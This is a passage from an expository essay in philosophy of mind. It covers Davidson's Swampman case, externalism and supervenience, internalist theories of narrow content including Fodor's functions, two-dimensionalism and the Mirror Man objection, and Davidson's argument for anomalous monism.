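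Davidson has a partial reply. At the start of the 1986 address, he listed the evidence we use to find out what people think, including their histories as well as what they say and do. An interpreter who learned about the lightning could withdraw her interpretation, just as a shopkeeper withdraws her judgement about a banknote on learning that it came from a forger. Swampman's lack of thoughts can therefore be discovered, and Davidson had ruled out only facts that cannot be.

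But the reply does not remove the conflict, because Davidson ruled out hidden facts about meaning on the grounds that children learn words from the way adults use them. Swampman could teach a child the word "snake" by using it whenever snakes are about and correcting her when she applies it to a hosepipe. She would learn the word as well from him as from Davidson, because his lack of a past does not affect anything she needs in order to learn it. The facts about how children learn therefore do not show that Swampman means nothing.

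When Swampman first walks out of the swamp and heads for the house, we would naturally explain this by saying that he wants to go home and believes that home is this way. Leclerc asks how else we could explain it, and also doubts that Swampman could talk as the story requires, because using a word in a new situation involves judging that the situation is like earlier ones, and Swampman has no earlier ones. But if the replica is exact, his brain will respond to the new situation as Davidson's would have, and his mouth will produce the same sounds. Davidson can say that Swampman's behaviour has a complete physical explanation and no psychological one, but he then has to accept that a false psychological explanation would allow Davidson's friends to predict everything Swampman does.

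### When would he start to think?

Suppose Swampman sees the moon on his first night and says "There's the moon". One sighting can hardly make the moon a regular cause of his saying those words. After a hundred such nights he has the kind of history Davidson requires, but he doesn't seem to have acquired it on any particular night.

The lack of a sharp boundary is not in itself a serious problem. A man can go bald without the loss of any single hair making him bald, and Davidson admitted that we have no good words for the stages between a baby's first responses and a child's first thoughts. The problem is that a child gains new abilities at each of those stages, while Swampman could talk about the moon on his first night as well as he ever will. If he starts to think some weeks later, nothing about how he uses the word "moon" will have changed.

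It is also unclear which thoughts he would have first. He would soon have dealt with plenty of cups and chairs, but his remarks about Davidson's childhood would have no connection with anything he had met. Perhaps he could borrow the names in them from Davidson's relatives, as Luke borrowed the name "Peano". On Kripke's account, however, a borrower must intend to use the name as other people do, and Swampman starts with no intentions. Once he had enough thoughts to form intentions, he would also come to believe many false things about his own past that he had been saying for weeks without believing them. This would be a strange way to acquire beliefs, but Davidson could consistently accept it, because he claimed only that people's basic perceptual beliefs must be mostly true.

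### What an imaginary duplicate can show

Some philosophers think we should not expect to learn much from Swampman. In 1996 the journal *Mind & Language* published several papers about him, including a short one by Daniel Dennett. Dennett compared him with a shark born to a cow, and with an object that has the inner structure of a magnet but doesn't attract iron. Physicists who found such an object would have more urgent questions than whether to call it a magnet. Since the structure and the attraction always go together, physicists lose nothing by leaving that question open. Dennett thought that a normal thinker's inner organisation and history also always go together, so philosophers lose nothing by leaving open whether Swampman counts as a thinker.

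Millikan raises a similar doubt through a story from William James. A squirrel clung to a tree trunk, and as a man walked round the tree, the squirrel kept moving so that it always faced him. Friends argued about whether the man had gone round the squirrel. He had in the sense of passing to its north, east, south and west, but not in the sense of passing from its front to its side to its back. Once they had distinguished these meanings, there was nothing left to argue about. A normal thinker has human ancestors, a history of dealing with things, a certain arrangement inside the head, and dispositions to respond to what is around. Swampman has only the arrangement and the dispositions, so the question whether he "thinks" may only be about how to use the word. Millikan says that anyone who discusses Swampman has to show that the question is about more than that.

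Her first attempt to do so concerns scientific classification. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of other frogs' genes and natural selection removes most of the variations. Millikan calls a group a real kind if such generalisations hold across its members for a good reason. Human beings form a real kind because they are related by descent, and she thinks human psychology is about members of that kind. Swampman is not a member. We could learn from him that Davidson is tall and speaks French with an accent, because the two have the same constitution. But we can infer that Swampman has a human reflex only from his match with one particular human. Karen Neander, writing about a "Swampcow" in the same issue, defended the historical approach on similar grounds. Biologists' definition of species excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*, and she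 did not think philosophers should interfere with it.

This does not settle whether Swampman thinks. A visitor from another planet would not belong to our species either, but might still think. Millikan relies on a further claim to exclude Swampman but not the visitor: an activity is thinking only if it has a purpose, which Swampman's brain cannot have because it was not selected for anything. That claim is part of teleosemantics and needs its own defence.

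Millikan's argument about reference is more useful to Davidson. Sosa had suggested that a person's dispositions might be enough for having a concept, whatever her past. On this view, Swampman's word "apple" would be about apples because he is disposed to use it when there are apples around. Millikan asks which circumstances count. We can't count only those that actually occur, since Swampman may never come across some of the things he has words for, and may never discover some of his mistakes. He could see Davidson's wife's sister in the garden and mistake her for Davidson's wife. But if we count every circumstance that could occur, we include too much, since Swampman is also disposed to say "rabbit" when a mechanical one runs past at Disneyland, and "apple" about any fruit on a distant planet that looks like one.

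Millikan points out that conditions are normal only relative to a group or a past, which is a problem for the natural answer that only normal conditions count. Conditions that are normal for us are not normal for a fish that lives three miles down. People also differ from one another, because each of us has trained on different things under different conditions. A laboratory technician, for example, can recognise things through instruments that mean nothing to anyone else. Swampman has no species and no training, so no set of conditions is normal for him.

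This gives Davidson a reason to bring in the past that does not depend on intuitions about Swampman. But the argument does not establish his conclusion that Swampman has no thoughts. Millikan shows that it is hard to say what Swampman's words refer to without mentioning history. Davidson held that there is always more than one acceptable interpretation of a speaker, so he could have concluded instead that Swampman's thoughts are less definite than ours.

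David Papineau defended historical theories of content by comparing them with the discovery that water is H2O. Imagining a watery liquid with a different composition does not refute that discovery, because the discovery is about the stuff actually around us. Similarly, if beliefs in fact get their contents from their history, imagining beliefs without a history does not refute the theory. Papineau was defending a reductive theory, the kind Davidson opposed. But Davidson conceded that his own externalism rests partly on what people are like, so he could use a similar defence.

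A more radical objection is that the story makes no sense. *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* points out that the replica appears in a different part of the swamp. His brain would register Davidson's position and posture, which would clash with everything he saw and felt, and he might be permanently insane. Having the replica appear exactly where Davidson stood seems to avoid this problem. The paper replies that he would then also need Davidson's past, and would just be Davidson under another name, but it isn't clear why appearing in the same place would require having the same past. The paper also argues that a being created in an instant would not be moving through time as we are. But physicists routinely describe how fast something is moving at an instant, and an exact replica would match Davidson in that respect too.

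Millikan adds, as comic relief, that Swampman may be physically impossible. Biologists told her that the large molecules in a body won't form just because their parts collide. Physicists told her that any process can in principle run backwards, so a decomposed Davidson could reassemble himself. But a Swampman formed this way would also run backwards, with his cells growing younger and light coming out of his eyes.

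In a 1999 reply quoted by Borgoni and Souza, Davidson wrote of Swampman and the omniscient interpreter, "I regret these sorties into science fiction". Borgoni and Souza conclude that the case for externalism is better made without Swampman. They seem to be right, because even in 1987 Davidson based his externalism on how people learn words and used Swampman only as an illustration.

### Does the mind depend on the body alone?

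In 1970 Davidson claimed that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that events alike in all physical respects cannot differ mentally. His verdict on Swampman contradicts this claim if "all physical respects" covers only what is inside the body.

1. When Swampman appears, he is exactly as Davidson was inside a moment earlier.
2. Davidson had many beliefs at that earlier moment, and Swampman has none.
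3. So a person's beliefs do not supervene on what is inside the body.

Someone who thinks Swampman has beliefs will reject the second step. But any externalist has to accept the conclusion anyway, because of cases like Putnam's aluminium and molybdenum pans.

Davidson accepted it too. He wrote that he and Swampman differ "even in the physical world", since they have different causal histories and are separate physical objects. He had called them physically identical in the sense that two neckties can be identical. His 1993 definition of supervenience, reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, clarifies the repair. A predicate supervenes on a set of other predicates if it never distinguishes things that the set cannot distinguish. Suppose the set describes only the present state of a body, such as its weight and the arrangement of its neurons. The predicate "believes that the moon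 is out" may be true of Davidson and false of Swampman although nothing in the set distinguishes them, so it does not supervene. If we add "was part of a tree a minute ago", the set does distinguish them.

The wider set must also include facts about the thinker's surroundings, and about other people if Davidson is right that thought requires a second person. Leclerc reports two such proposals from Jaegwon Kim. One is to add the relevant parts of the environment to the base, meaning the facts on which the mental supervenes. The other is to adopt global supervenience, which says that two worlds alike in every physical respect must also be alike in every mental respect.

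The repair restores consistency, but Davidson can't include every kind of fact in the base. Every object is separate from every other, and no two people are in the same place at the same time. If such facts counted as physical respects, no two thinkers would be physically alike, and the claim would be true whatever minds were like. So his remark that he and Swampman are separate objects does not help, and the repair has to depend entirely on the difference in their histories.

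It is then hard to say how much history to include. The relevant part seems to be when a person learned words and came to recognise things, but "learned" and "recognise" are themselves mental terms. Davidson could avoid choosing by including the whole physical past, but then two people whose pasts differ by a single raindrop are not physically alike, and the claim no longer implies that they share any thoughts. Global supervenience has the same weakness. A world that differed from ours by one atom in a distant galaxy could contain no minds at all without violating the principle. Nobody believes that a raindrop or an atom matters so much, but the principle doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

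Davidson later weakened the claim further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he settled on "weak" supervenience, which links physical and mental properties only in the actual world. With a different past or different laws of nature, the same physical properties might go with other mental properties, or with none. Since no Swampman has ever appeared, he is not a counterexample to this claim, even if mental properties are said to supervene on the body alone. But if the claim holds only for that reason, it shows only that such duplicates don't occur.

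*A dilemma for anomalous monism* (McLaughlin, 2015) describes a dilemma that Kim is often thought to have posed for Davidson. If Davidson meant weak supervenience, he failed to say how the mental depends on the physical. If he meant strong supervenience, which holds across all possible worlds, he contradicted his own view that no strict laws connect the two. McLaughlin thinks this is a false dilemma, but he raises a related one that he considers serious and unresolved.

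Davidson also has to deny that the present state of a person's brain determines what that person now thinks. On his view, a scientist who knew everything about the present state of Swampman's brain could not tell whether it belonged to a philosopher or to something that had never had a thought. Leclerc argues that externalism is also incompatible with the claim that each mental event is a brain event. That doesn't follow from the failure of supervenience alone, since a sunburn can be a state of the skin even though it counts as a sunburn only because of its cause. But Swampman's arm rises whenever Davidson's would have, and from the same physical causes inside the body. If Davidson had thoughts and Swampman has none, it is hard to see how Davidson's thoughts helped raise his arm.

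## Narrow content: what internalists put in place of ordinary content

Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar are both thirsty. Each thinks "There's water in that glass" and reaches for the glass with exactly the same movement. If Putnam and Burge are right, the twins have different beliefs, because Oscar's is about H2O and Twin Oscar's is about XYZ. Yet they seem to reach for the same reason. An internalist can therefore grant that ordinary content is wide and add that the twins' beliefs also share a narrow content.

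Some internalists see no need for a second kind of content, because they think ordinary content is already narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* lists Crane and Gabriel Segal among them. Segal points out that people have had concepts of witches and of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Neither exists, but people with these concepts reasoned and acted just as they would have if witches and phlogiston had been real. Segal suspects that our concept of water depends just as little on our surroundings. An externalist can answer that a word with nothing to refer to, like "water" on Dry Earth, needs some fallback meaning, but that our word "water" doesn't, because it refers to something.

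John Searle also held that ordinary content is in the head, though he accepted much of what Putnam said about pointing. In *Intentionality* (1983) he argued that when Oscar sees water, part of the content of his experience is that something is causing this very experience. By "water" Oscar can mean whatever has the same structure as the stuff causing it. The twins refer to different liquids because each is thinking of his own experience. Searle is an awkward kind of internalist because, on his view, the twins' thoughts differ slightly in content even though nothing outside their heads fixes that content.

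### Two jobs for narrow content

One reason for wanting narrow content comes from psychology. Putnam gave the name "methodological solipsism" to the assumption that no psychological state, strictly speaking, requires anything to exist except the person who is in it. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of psychology, defended this assumption in 1980 as a research strategy. He thought of the mind as a kind of computer that manipulates symbols according to their form and has no access to what they stand for. Psychologists who follow his strategy ignore the outside world when they explain how one thought leads to another, though they need not deny that it exists, as solipsists do.

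Fodor gave a more direct argument in 1987. We explain what people do by the contents of their beliefs and desires, so these contents must help to cause behaviour. But Fodor thought that a thing's causal powers depend only on how it is inside. If an astronaut on the Moon lifts a weight that you can't lift on Earth, that doesn't show that the astronaut is stronger, because a fair test would put you both in the same place. Similarly, Oscar gets H2O from his tap and Twin Oscar gets XYZ, but in the same kitchen they would get the same liquid. Fodor concluded that the twins have the same causal powers, so the content that explains their behaviour must be one they share. Burge denies that causal powers have to depend only on how a thing is inside.

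Internalists also use narrow content to describe how things seem to the thinker. Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who grows up believing what he expresses by "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English from the people around him without translating it, and comes to believe what he expresses by "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. The wide contents of his two beliefs contradict each other, but he has not reasoned badly, and reflection alone would not reveal the contradiction. A natural suggestion is that the beliefs have different narrow contents, which do not conflict.

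Robert Stalnaker agrees that we need to describe the world as Pierre takes it to be. But he says this description need not be narrow, because the way Pierre takes the world to be may depend on his surroundings. This seems a fair reply, since Pierre's case shows only that a thinker can have two ways of thinking about one city. It doesn't follow that a physical duplicate of Pierre in another world would share them.

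### Descriptions and the words in them

The most obvious candidate for a shared content is a description. Both twins might think of water as the clear, drinkable liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here. The description fits H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so together with each man's surroundings it would determine what he is thinking about. Without "around here", the description would fit both liquids if both planets exist.

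But we can construct new Twin Earth cases for the words in the description. On a third planet, the stuff in the lakes might be a solid, ground so finely that it pours and splashes, and people there might call such stuff "liquid". Oscar's duplicate there would not have our concept of a liquid, for the same reason that Twin Oscar does not have our concept of water. An internalist could replace "liquid" with a further description, but its words might be wide too, and so might the words in the next one. The internalist could try to stop at words for how things look, but Burge claims that people can misunderstand these words too, and that his argument about arthritis therefore applies to them. Anyone who shares Davidson's doubts about that argument will find this objection less worrying than the problem about "liquid".

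The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that narrowness could be a matter of degree. One content is narrower than another if it takes stranger surroundings for duplicates to stop sharing it. The description of water is narrower than the ordinary concept because duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth share it, though a duplicate on the planet of fine powder does not. This notion is useful, but adopting it means giving up the claim that duplicates must share a content whatever their surroundings.

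Block proposed in 1986 that narrow content should be a thought's role in reasoning, which nobody would have to put into words. Suppose that a person who accepts both P and Q tends to accept P\*Q, and that a person who accepts P\*Q tends to accept both P and Q. We could reasonably conclude that "\*" means "and". The proposal works less well for "water", which figures in so many inferences that almost any new belief changes its role. By this account, Oscar's concept of water would change if he learned that camels store fat, not water, in their humps. Block left open whether such a role is a kind of content at all.

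### Fodor's functions

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor defined narrow content by what it is supposed to do. It is whatever the twins share that gives Oscar a belief about H2O on Earth and Twin Oscar a belief about XYZ on Twin Earth. In mathematical terms it is a function, a rule that assigns one output to each input. The inputs are contexts and the outputs are wide contents. For the thought "Water is wet" the function includes these two entries:

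| Context | Wide content |
|---|---|
| Earth | H2O is wet |
| Twin Earth | XYZ is wet |

Both twins have the same function from contexts to contents, and each twin's context determines what his thought is about. That context has to include his past, because if someone swapped the twins overnight, Oscar's "water" thoughts would still be about H2O the next morning.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker and Block objected that such a function isn't a content. A content represents things as being a certain way, and so is true in some circumstances and false in others. Suppose that both twins think "Lake Superior is full of water" and that the lake is full of XYZ. Twin Oscar's thought is true and Oscar's is false, although the function is the same. So the function has truth conditions only relative to a context. Fodor admitted that nobody can state a narrow content in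 English, because English sentences have wide contents.

Fodor could reply that the meaning of "I" works in the same way, since "I" doesn't pick anybody out until somebody speaks. The comparison shows that a function can be part of meaning, but not that a function can specify how things seem to Oscar, since the function alone does not represent the lake as being any way at all. At best, then, Fodor's functions could do the first of the two jobs, and by 1995 he no longer thought psychology needed them.

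### Supposing that Twin Earth is actual

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson defend an account on which narrow contents do have truth conditions. It depends on the difference between treating a world as a way things might have been and treating it as the way things actually are. Putnam treats the XYZ world in the first way when he says that if XYZ had filled our lakes instead of H2O, it would not have been water. We treat it in the second way when we suppose that chemists announce that our lakes contain XYZ after all. We would then conclude that water is XYZ rather than that the lakes contain no water.

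Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks "That beaker contains water". There are two possible worlds, one where the lakes and the beaker contain H2O and one where they contain XYZ. Each row of the table takes one of these worlds as actual, which determines what "water" refers to, and each column is a world we use the thought to describe.

| | Describing the H2O world | Describing the XYZ world |
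|---|---|---|
| **If the H2O world is actual** | True | False |
| **If the XYZ world is actual** | False | True |

Each row gives a wide content. The top row gives the content that the beaker contains H2O, which is true in the first world and false in the second. The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the narrow content, which we evaluate in each world by supposing that world is the actual one. The twins' wide contents are in different rows, but the twins have the same narrow content.

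The diagonal is true in both of these worlds, but not in every world. If the lakes contained H2O and the beaker contained sulphuric acid, Oscar's thought would be false. The diagonal for "Water is H2O" is true in the first world and false in the second, which fits the fact that nobody in 1750 could have told which world was actual. If someone applied the word "water" to anything clear and drinkable, all four cells of the table above would be "true", and there would be no need for a second kind of content.

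Narrow contents of this kind need worlds with a marked centre, consisting of a person and a time, to capture thoughts about "me" and "now". To find out which centred worlds a thought fits, Chalmers asks what the thinker ought to conclude on learning that a given one is actual. The thinker only has to judge cases, not describe water. But a description of a case that uses the word "water" assumes what the thinker is supposed to work out, so Chalmers allows only "I", "now" and words for which nobody can construct a Twin Earth case. Critics doubt that there are enough such words, which is the same problem that arose with "liquid". It is also unclear how to apply the method to a dog.

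Block and Stalnaker argued that anyone who fills in the diagonal by imagining Oscar's thought in different worlds must say what makes it the same thought in each. If only the mental symbols have to be the same, there will be worlds where those symbols mean that dogs have fur. If the wide content has to be the same, we have to exclude Twin Oscar's world. If the narrow content has to be the same, we must know what it is before we can fill in the diagonal. Chalmers largely avoids this problem because he asks what the actual Oscar should say about each world, whether or not that world contains his thought.

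### Content from conscious experience

Other internalists start from what it is like to have an experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 as follows.

1. Conscious experience by itself determines a good deal of content.
2. What is inside a thinker by itself determines the thinker's conscious experience.
3. So what is inside a thinker by itself determines a good deal of content.

Philosophers call content of this kind phenomenal intentionality. Its defenders support both premises with a version of the brain in a vat, in which aliens build an exact duplicate of your brain and connect it to a computer that keeps it matching yours. The duplicate would plausibly have experiences just like yours, and if you seem to see a desk, it would plausibly also take there to be a desk. By the same reasoning, Swampman would have thoughts as soon as he was conscious.

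Davidson and Putnam would accept at most that the duplicate's experiences feel the same. On their view, its thoughts are about whatever regularly causes them, and no desk has ever caused them. So the vat example supports the first premise only for people who already find internalism plausible. Fred Dretske, William Lycan and Michael Tye reject the second premise. They hold that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and that what it represents depends partly on the outside world.

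It is also unclear how much content experience could determine. The theory is most plausible for perception, because it is hard to describe what it is like to see a desk without saying that there seems to be a desk. A belief about arthritis has no such obvious feel. Horgan, Tienson and George Graham argue that beliefs and desires have a distinctive feel too, and that all other content derives from the content of experience. Brian Loar held that any adequate theory must capture how a person conceives of things from the inside. Uriah Kriegel suggested that a concept picks out a power to produce certain responses, so the twins' "water" concepts could stand for one property that both liquids have. XYZ and H2O would then both fall under Oscar's narrow concept, and the theory would have to explain separately why his word is true of only one.

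### Mirror Man

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne tried to refute all these proposals together in their book *Narrow Content* (2018). In *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they explain that it is easy to assign contents that duplicates share, since one could assign the same content to every thought. They ask whether any such assignment would be useful. To be useful, it should at least ensure that a thought's content and circumstances together settle whether the thought is true.

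They then look for circumstances that, together with a thought's content, would be enough to determine whether the thought is true. Two duplicates sit in identical offices, and each thinks "I am in room 250", but only one is right. If their thoughts have the same content, the circumstances must include who is thinking as well as which world the thinker is in. Loop Lady's inner life repeats exactly, and a thought that is true the first time may be false the next, so the circumstances must also include the time. A world, a person and a time together make up a centred world.

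The case of Mirror Man shows that specifying the person, time and world is not enough to settle whether a thought with a given narrow content is true. The left half of his body and brain is a mirror image of the right half. On one side he sees the philosopher Kit Fine, on the other a perfect waxwork, and he thinks of each "Kit is human". The two thoughts play exactly matching roles inside him, so they must have the same narrow content. Yet one is true and the other false, even though they belong to the same person at the same time in the same world. An internalist could add the thought itself to the list of circumstances, but then almost any way of assigning contents to thoughts would pass the test. Even giving every thought the same content would pass, because the differences between the thoughts would account for which are true.

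Some replies question the Mirror Man case itself. Anandi Hattiangadi suggested in 2019 that Mirror Man's two hemispheres are really two thinkers. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne’s Narrow Content*, objects that the case assumes we can point to part of a brain and ask what that particular thought means. Stalnaker, for one, thinks we ascribe beliefs to whole people to explain what they do. Davidson's interpreter also ascribes beliefs this way, so Davidson had reason to share the objection. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne later conceded that Mirror Man would not threaten one way of assigning narrow contents to whole thinkers.

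Jerzak also doubts that left and right halves are exact duplicates. He supposes that a lemon and an orange differ only in that one contains the mirror image of a molecule in the other. The two fruits would be duplicates by Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's standard, yet a baker who asked for a lemon and got an orange could reasonably complain. Even if content depended on what is inside a person plus a fact about left and right, it would still not depend on water as Putnam claimed. But Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne can describe other cases, such as a spherical thinker with rotational symmetry.

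Chalmers, in his 2018 review of *Narrow Content*, accepts that the argument defeats narrow content based on ordinary centred worlds, but he denies that it refutes internalism. He imagines a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy who thinks, of each of two matching people, that this person is being observed. Someone outside the galaxy is watching only one of them. By the same reasoning, the contents of the two thoughts would depend on something outside the galaxy, which is absurd. Chalmers concludes that content depends on which particular things are involved, not only on what they are like, and that those things may all be inside the thinker. One of Mirror Man's thoughts could be about whatever is causing this experience, and the other about whatever is causing that one.

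Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, point out that this is very close to Searle's view. They add that internalists take for granted that a thought's content must be something the thinker represents, and that the book leaves this condition out. Someone who thinks about the weather does not represent that 2+2=4, so a theory that assigned this content to every thought would fail at once. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five ways to understand the story and argues that it does not refute internalism on any of them. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, complains that the book fails to separate thoughts involving words like "I" and "this" from other thoughts. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also dislikes the book's framework, but thinks a more traditional one would strengthen the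 case against internalism.

Contents that involve particular experiences raise two difficulties. First, the thought that Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular ought to be knowable without evidence. If each use of the name referred to whatever caused that use, we would need evidence to know that both referred to the same man. Chalmers suggests that both uses belong to one mental word-type, and that the content involves the type. Second, narrow content was supposed to explain why the twins both reach for the glass by saying that they believe the same thing. If the contents of their beliefs involve each twin's own experiences, those contents are only similar. That may be enough for psychologists, who explain behaviour by kinds of state, but it is less than internalists first promised.

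### Davidson on objects before the mind

Davidson objected to a picture of thinking that he believed lay behind the search for inner contents. On this picture, to think is to have an object before the mind, such as an idea or a meaning. The object has to determine which thought the person is having, and it can't have any features that could escape her. *Knowing One's Own Mind*, which defends our knowledge of our own thoughts, argues that nothing can meet both demands. If the object that determines her thought has a feature she doesn't know about, then in a sense she doesn't know which object it is, and so doesn't know what she is thinking. Only an object that was exactly as it seemed could avoid this problem, and Davidson denied that there are any.

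The objection is serious for anyone who introduces narrow content as the part of a thought that is completely open to the thinker. It is less serious for Fodor or Chalmers. Nobody could survey a function defined on every possible context, or an infinite set of worlds, but neither philosopher has to say that Oscar does. They can say that theorists use these objects to classify his thoughts. Davidson similarly compared ordinary contents to the numbers we use to keep track of weights. A stone can weigh five kilograms without any special relation to the number five. Davidson's objection then does not settle whether theorists should classify the twins' thoughts together, because that depends on what the classification is for.

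### What counts as internal

Internalists and their critics also disagree about which facts are internal. Farkas (2003), in *What Is Externalism?*, argues that the skin is the wrong boundary between internal and external facts. In 1750, Oscar has meningitis and Twin Oscar has a disease with the same symptoms, caused by a different bacterium. Each thinks "Meningitis is dangerous". Anyone who accepts Putnam's argument about water should agree that these thoughts also differ in content, but the bacteria that make the difference are inside the two men's bodies.

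Farkas thinks the case bears on externalism even though the men are not physical duplicates. She compares requiring exact physical likeness to requiring that the twins also wear identical neckties. It would then be true that content does not depend only on a person's body and necktie, but the neckties would be irrelevant, and she thinks exact physical likeness is too. The relevant likeness is that things seem the same to both men, so that neither would notice if someone swapped them. On her definition, internalists hold that thinkers whose situations are indistinguishable in this way must have the same thoughts.

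Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, agrees that the skin is the wrong boundary but thinks that Farkas's definition also fails. On that definition, externalists must deny that we have special access to our own thoughts, although most of them say that we do. It also implies that Dretske and Tye's view, that surroundings affect how things seem, is incoherent. Suppose we instead call a fact internal if it does not depend on the physical surroundings. A philosopher might hold that Oscar can think about arthritis only if the experts around him have the concept, and that having a concept is not a physical matter. The definition would count her as an internalist, though she is plainly an externalist. Another definition calls a fact internal if it does not require the existence of anything distinct from the thinker. Gertler grants that this sorts the main views correctly,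 but it is uninformative, because the original question was what counts as distinct from the thinker.

Gertler wants philosophers to drop the debate because of failures like these. Philosophers can still ask about thinkers who are alike in one stated respect, such as physical duplicates, but the answer may depend on which respect they choose. Chalmers and his opponents could agree on every fact about Mirror Man's thoughts and still disagree about whether those facts refute internalism.

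## Davidson's argument that the mental cannot be reduced to the physical

If content depends on a thinker's surroundings and past, believing that it is raining can't simply be a kind of brain state. A reductionist could still try to define the belief by the brain, surroundings and past together. Davidson argued against all such reductions in *Mental Events*, before Putnam published the Twin Earth story, and his argument doesn't rely on externalism. He also argued there that mental events are physical, using the failure of reduction as one of his premises.

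### Three principles that seem to conflict

Davidson starts from three claims, all of which he accepts:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental events.
2. If one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
3. No strict law allows anyone to predict or explain mental events.

He illustrates the first with the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck*. If someone sank the ship, that person's perceptions, calculations and decisions caused bodily movements, and the movements caused the sinking. Physical events also cause mental ones, as when an approaching ship causes a sailor to believe that a ship is approaching.

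A strict law has to include everything that could prevent the effect, so it needs no "other things being equal" clause. It can still give only a probability. For example, a law that gives an atom an even chance of decaying within the hour is strict if no further information could improve the prediction.

The three claims seem inconsistent. Suppose rain causes Ruth to believe that it is raining. By the second claim, a strict law covers the rain and her forming the belief. This law would seem to state the conditions in which rain produces such beliefs, but the third claim rules out any law of that kind. Davidson compared the problem with Immanuel Kant's eighteenth-century question of how a human action can be free and also belong to a natural world governed by laws. Like Kant, he thought the contradiction was only apparent.

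### Causes, laws and descriptions

His solution depends on a difference between causing and explaining. One event causes another however we describe them, but whether we have explained the effect depends on the descriptions we choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was also the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day caused the bridge to collapse, but saying so doesn't explain the collapse.

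Laws depend on descriptions too. A law is a general statement about kinds of event, so we can apply it to a particular event only by describing the event in the law's terms. There is no law that newsworthy events make bridges collapse, but there may be one about blasts of a certain force and steel of a certain strength. So the second claim requires only that a cause and its effect have some descriptions that fit a strict law, even if nobody ordinarily uses those descriptions.

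This removes the contradiction and also gives Davidson his argument that mental events are physical. Suppose Ruth looks out of the window at eight o'clock and sees rain.

1. The rain caused Ruth's coming to believe that it was raining.
2. So the two events have descriptions that fit a strict law.
3. No strict law contains mental terms, so this law does not describe the second event as someone's coming to believe something.
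4. Only physics can provide strict laws, so the law describes both events in physical terms.
5. An event that has a physical description is a physical event.
6. So Ruth's coming to believe that it was raining was a physical event.

The same reasoning applies if her decision to take an umbrella causes her arm to move. Davidson suspected that all mental events interact with physical events, perhaps through other mental events, but he claimed to have proved his conclusion only for mental events that do.

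The argument does not establish which physical event was Ruth's coming to believe. Even someone who knew the whole physical history of the world might be unable to predict or explain a single mental event described in mental terms. Davidson therefore called his monism "bland". He thought it gave no reason to say that Bach's conceiving *The Art of Fugue* was "nothing but" a complex event in the brain.

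David Lewis argued for a stronger conclusion in 1966. He defined each kind of mental state by its typical causes and effects, including its effects on the body, and he assumed that physics can explain any physical event that has an explanation. It follows that each kind of mental state is the kind of physical state that explains those effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Related Views*, Lewis's argument begs the question against Descartes, who thought that some bodily movements have a mental explanation and no physical one. By contrast, Descartes could accept each of Davidson's three claims taken separately.

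But the three claims do not establish step 4. Davidson also needs a reason to think that strict laws must be physical. He says that physics promises to become a "comprehensive closed system", which implies that every physical event has a physical explanation. Descartes would reject this for the same reason he would reject Lewis's assumption. So Davidson's argument is less neutral between monism and dualism than it first seems.

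Davidson's later account of strict laws weakened the conclusion further. In 1999 he wrote that such laws would describe how forces and matter are distributed over a whole region at one time and at a later time. The region relevant to Ruth's belief would be much larger than Ruth. In the original paper he had said that physical terms could single out each mental event, but now he claimed only that some physical description applies to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "occurs in the Milky Way" might be enough. A claim that weak would still contradict Descartes, who denied that thoughts have any location, but few people would call it materialism.

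### Must a strict law cover every cause and effect?

In 1970 Davidson assumed that causes and effects fall under strict laws, and he described his proof of monism as "at best conditional". Elizabeth Anscombe objected to assumptions of this kind in 1971. We can be sure that striking a particular match caused it to light, even though we know that many struck matches don't light.

Davidson can reply that an exact law may cover the match under a different description, in terms of its chemistry and the surrounding air. He thought that rough generalisations about matches give us reason to believe such a law exists. This reply answers Anscombe's objection but does not show that the law exists. Nobody seems able to state a strict law, and scientists manage well without one.

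Davidson tried to fill this gap in 1995. He argued that causes produce changes, and that we need laws to tell real changes from changes that exist only in our way of talking. Chemists once described burning as the release of phlogiston, but no genuine law mentions phlogiston, so nothing ever changed by losing it. He added that what counts as a change depends on a theory. According to Aristotle's physics, a stone moving steadily in a straight line is changing, so its motion needs a cause. Newton's physics does not count this motion as a change, so it needs no cause.

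The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hedged laws could be enough for all of this. Chemists can reject phlogiston because they don't need it even for their rough generalisations. Newton's principle about steady motion is too general to predict what any particular event will cause. The objection seems right. If hedged laws are enough for causation, rain could cause Ruth's belief under a rough generalisation about what people believe when they see rain, and we couldn't infer from this whether the belief is physical.

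### Why no strict law mentions the mental

Davidson rules out reduction by claiming that no strict law mentions the mental. He argues that a strict law could not be purely mental, because a blow to the head can interrupt even a reliable sequence of thoughts. A law without exceptions would therefore have to mention physical conditions too. This leaves the question of whether a strict law could combine mental and physical terms, or pair a kind of mental state with a kind of physical state.

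Davidson allows that a true generalisation might do so. If only finitely many people ever believe that it is raining, a long list of physical descriptions could pick out exactly those people. But the list would not be a law, because a law lets us infer what will happen in new cases, or what would have happened in different circumstances. Davidson compares "All emeralds are green" with "All emeralds are grue", where "grue" is the invented word that Kripke also used. Every emerald examined so far fits both statements, but only the first gives us a reason to expect anything about the next emerald. He thinks that mental and physical terms are as badly matched as "emerald" and "grue", except that generalisations that combine them can still be useful rules of thumb.

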